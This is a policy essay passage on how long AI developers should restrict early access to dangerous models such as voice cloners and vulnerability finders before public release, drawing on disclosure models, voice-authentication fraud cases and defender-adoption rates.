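Computer security researchers have faced a similar timing problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's vendor privately and waits before publishing it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long this wait should be when the vendor can choose how quickly to write a patch. In its model, the best deadline gives the vendor enough time to fix the flaw but not enough to put it off. The usual wait became 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

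This suggests that a stage should have an end date, because defenders may not hurry if the developer will wait for them indefinitely. But the comparison has limits. A software vendor can fix its own product and will be embarrassed if it misses the deadline. When a developer publishes a voice cloner, the defenders are thousands of banks, phone companies and families, many of whom will never hear about the deadline.

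Landolt and colleagues adapted the idea to the release of AI models that can find software flaws. They model a contest between a defender and an attacker in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take another nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model used.

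Their probabilities for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give these average times for a single flaw, leaving out attacks that start from a patch:

| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

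Giving the stronger model to both sides speeds up both but leaves the defender further behind. If only the defender gets it, the defender finishes before the attacker, but most users still won't have installed the patch when the attacker is ready.

For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculated that defenders should have the model to themselves for 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks if there are two. Both figures assume that each week of delay causes a loss equal to 5% of the damage one fully exposed flaw does in a week. A larger assumed loss shortens the stage. How fast defenders could write and test patches affected the results more than any of the attacker's abilities did, which is another reason to help defenders work faster.

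The probabilities are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the probabilities from benchmark results. When they varied the estimates, an early release to defenders remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases, but the best length for it changed. They present their result as support for the strategy, not as a precise duration.

The model also leaves out rival developers, so in it attackers get no better tools until the public release. This omission matters a great deal for a 24-week stage, because the chance that no substitute appears in that time is 79% if the lag averages 24 months but only 25% if it averages four months.

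### How fast are defences against cloned voices spreading?

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024, it encouraged four steps to prepare for convincing synthetic voices:

- phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information
- exploring policies to protect people's voices
- teaching the public what AI can do, including how people can use it to deceive
- developing better ways to trace the origin of audio and video

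It also said that any widely available cloning service should block voices that sound too much like prominent people. In June OpenAI described the four steps as goals of its limited release, but it set no dates and did not say how much progress would be enough.

Most of these defences don't require access to Voice Engine. A bank can stop accepting voiceprints, which are stored descriptions of customers' voices, without using a voice cloner. The stage therefore served mainly as a warning, and its value depended on how quickly people acted.

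Many organizations have kept voice authentication. In March 2023 a Guardian Australia reporter used a voice cloned from four minutes of speech to get past a voice check used by the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. Almost three years later, the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) still explained how callers could enroll a voiceprint. The ATO's website describes the method as reliable and secure.

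If defenders finished at Commey's baseline rate, fewer than one in 1,000 would take that long. The ATO may have no plans to retire its system, so we can't estimate an average from this one case. But it shows that a public demonstration and a warning from a leading AI company don't always lead to change.

Some technology companies have left the voice biometrics market. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its Voice ID service on May 20, 2025 and scheduled support to end a year later. Mitchell (2025) reported in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* that Google had removed its competing product from its website and that Microsoft was losing interest in its own.

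However, their customers didn't necessarily give up voiceprints. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon's customers could move their callers' enrolled voices to another company's system, and that a Massachusetts credit union with nearly 200,000 members was about to introduce voice authentication. Microsoft has since returned to the market. According to its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), the company planned to make voice authentication generally available in its call-center software on September 15, 2026.

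In July 2025, 16 months after OpenAI first warned against voice authentication, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference it was terrifying that some financial institutions accepted voiceprints (Fortune, 2025). ValidSoft, which sells voice authentication, had rejected OpenAI's advice as misguided and argued for improving the technology instead.

ValidSoft has an obvious interest in that argument, but retiring voiceprints does carry a risk. Callers who don't enroll with the ATO have to answer questions about themselves, and scammers can trick people into revealing the answers. Mitchell notes that such scams threaten security questions far more than voiceprints. Banks therefore need a stronger replacement, such as a check on the caller's phone, but Mitchell quotes a consultant who says phone companies haven't given businesses the data for this.

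Other defences have advanced unevenly. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) reports that systems that verify a caller's identity before the phone is answered cover nearly all subscribers in the United Kingdom. These systems help against a stranger using a bank's name, but they can't tell whether the caller's voice is synthetic. Detectors that do well in the laboratory become less accurate with background noise and compressed phone audio. Goldstein runs a company that sells fraud detection, which makes the admission about detectors more credible.

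Goldstein and Sattar say banks are still exploring watermarks. They suggest treating a missing watermark as a reason to investigate, but that would help little on an ordinary call, because a real person's voice has no watermark either.

Smaller banks may take longer to adopt new tools. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushing pace on need for advanced deepfake detection tools* cites a survey by DataVisor, another seller of fraud detection, in which 67% of anti-fraud and anti-money-laundering specialists said their organizations lacked the infrastructure for effective AI defences.

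Guidance for policymakers has also taken time. *How AI is supercharging identity fraud* (ABA Banking Journal, March 2026) described two recent papers from a US financial industry council on AI attacks against identity checks, one of them for policymakers. The papers concern authentication more than a person's rights over their own voice.

Public education can start quickly. Banks in Britain and Australia have warned customers about suspicious calls, and TVN24's *Przekonująco klonują głosy. Takie przestępstwa bankowe coraz trudniej wykryć* recommends that families agree on a secret password, which they can do in a few minutes. But Henry Ajder, an expert on AI-generated media, told CNN that ordinary people can't be expected to recognize a cloned voice. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries, advises people to look for other signs of fraud instead. There seems to be no good estimate of how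 many families have agreed on a password.

OpenAI began offering voice cloning to eligible customers in December 2025, about 20 months after announcing it. A determined organization could have replaced voice authentication in that time, but the ATO was still enrolling callers in it in January 2026. OpenAI might have achieved more with a shorter stage and a public deadline, though it could not have forced a bank or tax office to meet the deadline.

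### Clear speech or a close copy?

Mitchell considers calls from people posing as bank employees the greatest danger of synthetic voices to bank customers. A substitute model only has to speak clearly and naturally for these calls, because the caller doesn't need to sound like a particular person. An attacker who wants to get past a voiceprint check or pose as a victim's daughter also needs the model to imitate a specific voice well.

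The lag after Seed-TTS was about four months for clear English speech and about 24 months for close imitation. One way to choose a stage length is to end the stage once *P* reaches 90% of its maximum, after about 2.3/(μ + λ) years. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, but it shows how much the two kinds of attack differ.

| Average time defenders need | Only clear speech needed (4-month lag) | Close copy needed (24-month lag) |
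|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 5-month stage, 41% success | 9-month stage, 75% success |
| 12 months | 7-month stage, 23% success | 18-month stage, 60% success |
| 36 months | 8-month stage, 9% success | 33-month stage, 36% success |

If defenders need between 5 and 12 months, this rule gives a stage of 5 to 7 months for an attack that needs only clear speech, and 9 to 18 months for one that needs a close copy. If they need three years, even a 33-month stage would probably fail, so a developer shouldn't treat the bottom row as a reason to wait that long. The developer would do better to find a faster defence or keep the dangerous function under permanent control.

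These lengths apply only when a new model gives attackers something they can't already get. Open models can already produce speech clear enough for someone to pose as a bank employee, so withholding another model to prevent that would give defenders almost no extra time to prepare.

The 24-month lag needs similar caution because it comes from one unusually good model, which an attacker may not need to match. The Australian reporter beat a real voiceprint check in 2023, before ByteDance announced Seed-TTS, though that clone needed four minutes of recordings. A model that could do the same with a few seconds of noisy voicemail would threaten people whom existing tools can't easily imitate, so its developer would have a better reason for a long stage than the maker of another studio-quality voice cloner.

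### Dates, milestones and triggers

A developer can end a stage on a fixed date, when defenders reach a milestone, or when an outside event triggers a decision. OpenAI used a mixture for GPT-2. In August 2019 it planned to publish the full model within "a few months", but said that misuse or its partners' findings could change the plan.

A fixed date is easy to check and gives defenders a reason to hurry. It also lets customers and researchers know how long they will have to wait. But the developer has to choose the date before knowing how fast defenders will work or when a rival will catch up. The stage may end when the defenders' work is only half finished, or continue for months after withholding the model has stopped mattering.

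Milestones tie the length of a stage to actual protection. Commey suggests using tested patches, protected systems, coverage of important open-source software and help for organizations that couldn't otherwise deploy a fix. For voice cloning, a milestone might be that banks serving 80% of a country's customers no longer accept a voiceprint alone for large payments. "Phasing out voice authentication" is too vague a milestone because nobody can tell when it has been met.

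The weakness of milestones is that defenders may never reach them. A bank that dislikes the planned release could delay it by doing nothing, and a developer that profits from restricted access could choose milestones it doesn't expect anyone to meet. Setting a latest end date for each stage limits both problems.

Triggers cover events that the developer can't schedule. Commey's include a new open model, a fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protection. A comparable open release is the most important trigger for ending a stage early, since the developer's head start may already be over.

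The release of a comparable open model should lead to a review of the withheld model instead of its automatic release, because the open model may lack the dangerous ability. Thefts and secret copies may not trigger a review, because the developer may never learn of them.

A sensible plan for each stage combines milestones for ending it, a date by which it must end unless the developer publicly justifies an extension, and triggers for an earlier review. Project Glasswing had one of these elements, a promise to report publicly within 90 days, but no end date. Voice Engine's announcement included none of them.

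### Setting, reviewing and ending a stage

A developer could put these ideas together as follows:

1. Name the harm that the stage should reduce, and the ability an attacker would need. For a voice cloner, this might be imitating someone from five seconds of phone audio well enough to fool a relative.
2. Test existing open models and commercial services for that ability. If they already have it, a stage won't give defenders a head start against this harm.
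3. List the defences, who has to adopt each one, and whether they need the model, samples of its output or only a warning.
4. Estimate μ from how long similar changes have taken, including testing and adoption.
5. Estimate λ from the lag on the dangerous ability, add other routes such as theft, and calculate *P* for both a fast and a slow case.
6. Choose the shortest stage after which extra months add too little protection to justify their cost.
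7. Publish the end date, the milestones, the triggers and the test for a comparable model.
8. Review the stage at regular intervals and after every trigger, using the defenders' actual progress to update μ.
9. At the end, take the smallest useful next step. Hosted access with consent checks can come before the weights, because the developer can still withdraw it.

Suppose a company's new model can clone a voice from a low-quality voicemail, which existing tools can't do. Banks need a year on average to change their identity checks, so μ is 1. The company doesn't know whether open developers will take an average of four months or 24 months to match the model.

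| Length of stage | Success if the lag averages 4 months | Success if it averages 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 35% |
| 12 months | 25% | 52% |

The second six months are worth three percentage points in the fast case and 17 in the slow one. The company could therefore start with six months and decide later whether to extend. If it initially gives each lag a 50% probability, six months without a substitute would raise the probability of the slow one to 78%. That would favor an extension, unless recent open models had come close to matching the company's model or the banks had done nothing.

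The company might also find a faster defence. If banks could add a delay and a call-back to large payments within three months on average, a six-month stage would succeed 55% of the time in the fast case and 80% in the slow one. Both rates are higher than any it could achieve by waiting a full year for the slower defence.

### Objections to this procedure

Critics could reasonably say the calculation makes guesses look precise. Nobody has measured λ for fraud rings or μ for banks, and a developer could choose values that justify whatever it already wants to do. Publishing a range of values and the reasons for them would help outsiders check the decision. If plausible values give very different answers, the developer should choose a short stage that it can renew.

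Another objection is that a trigger lets the least cautious developer decide for everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe raised a similar concern about researchers who publish because they expect someone else to do so. A group that wanted a model released could also rush out a weak copy and claim it is comparable. Agreeing on the test in advance and having someone outside the company run it would make this harder, but it wouldn't stop a capable rival from publishing a real equivalent.

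Publishing the milestones could also help attackers by showing which defences are missing and how long they have to exploit the gap. Developers can report what share of banks have met each milestone, without naming those that haven't, just as security researchers often withhold details of an unfixed flaw.

The most serious objection is that the people at risk may have no say in the decision. A developer and several large banks might meet every milestone while small banks and elderly customers remain unprotected. *P* would look high because it counted only the chosen defenders. The milestones should therefore cover the people attackers are likely to target, even if that lowers the estimated chance of success.
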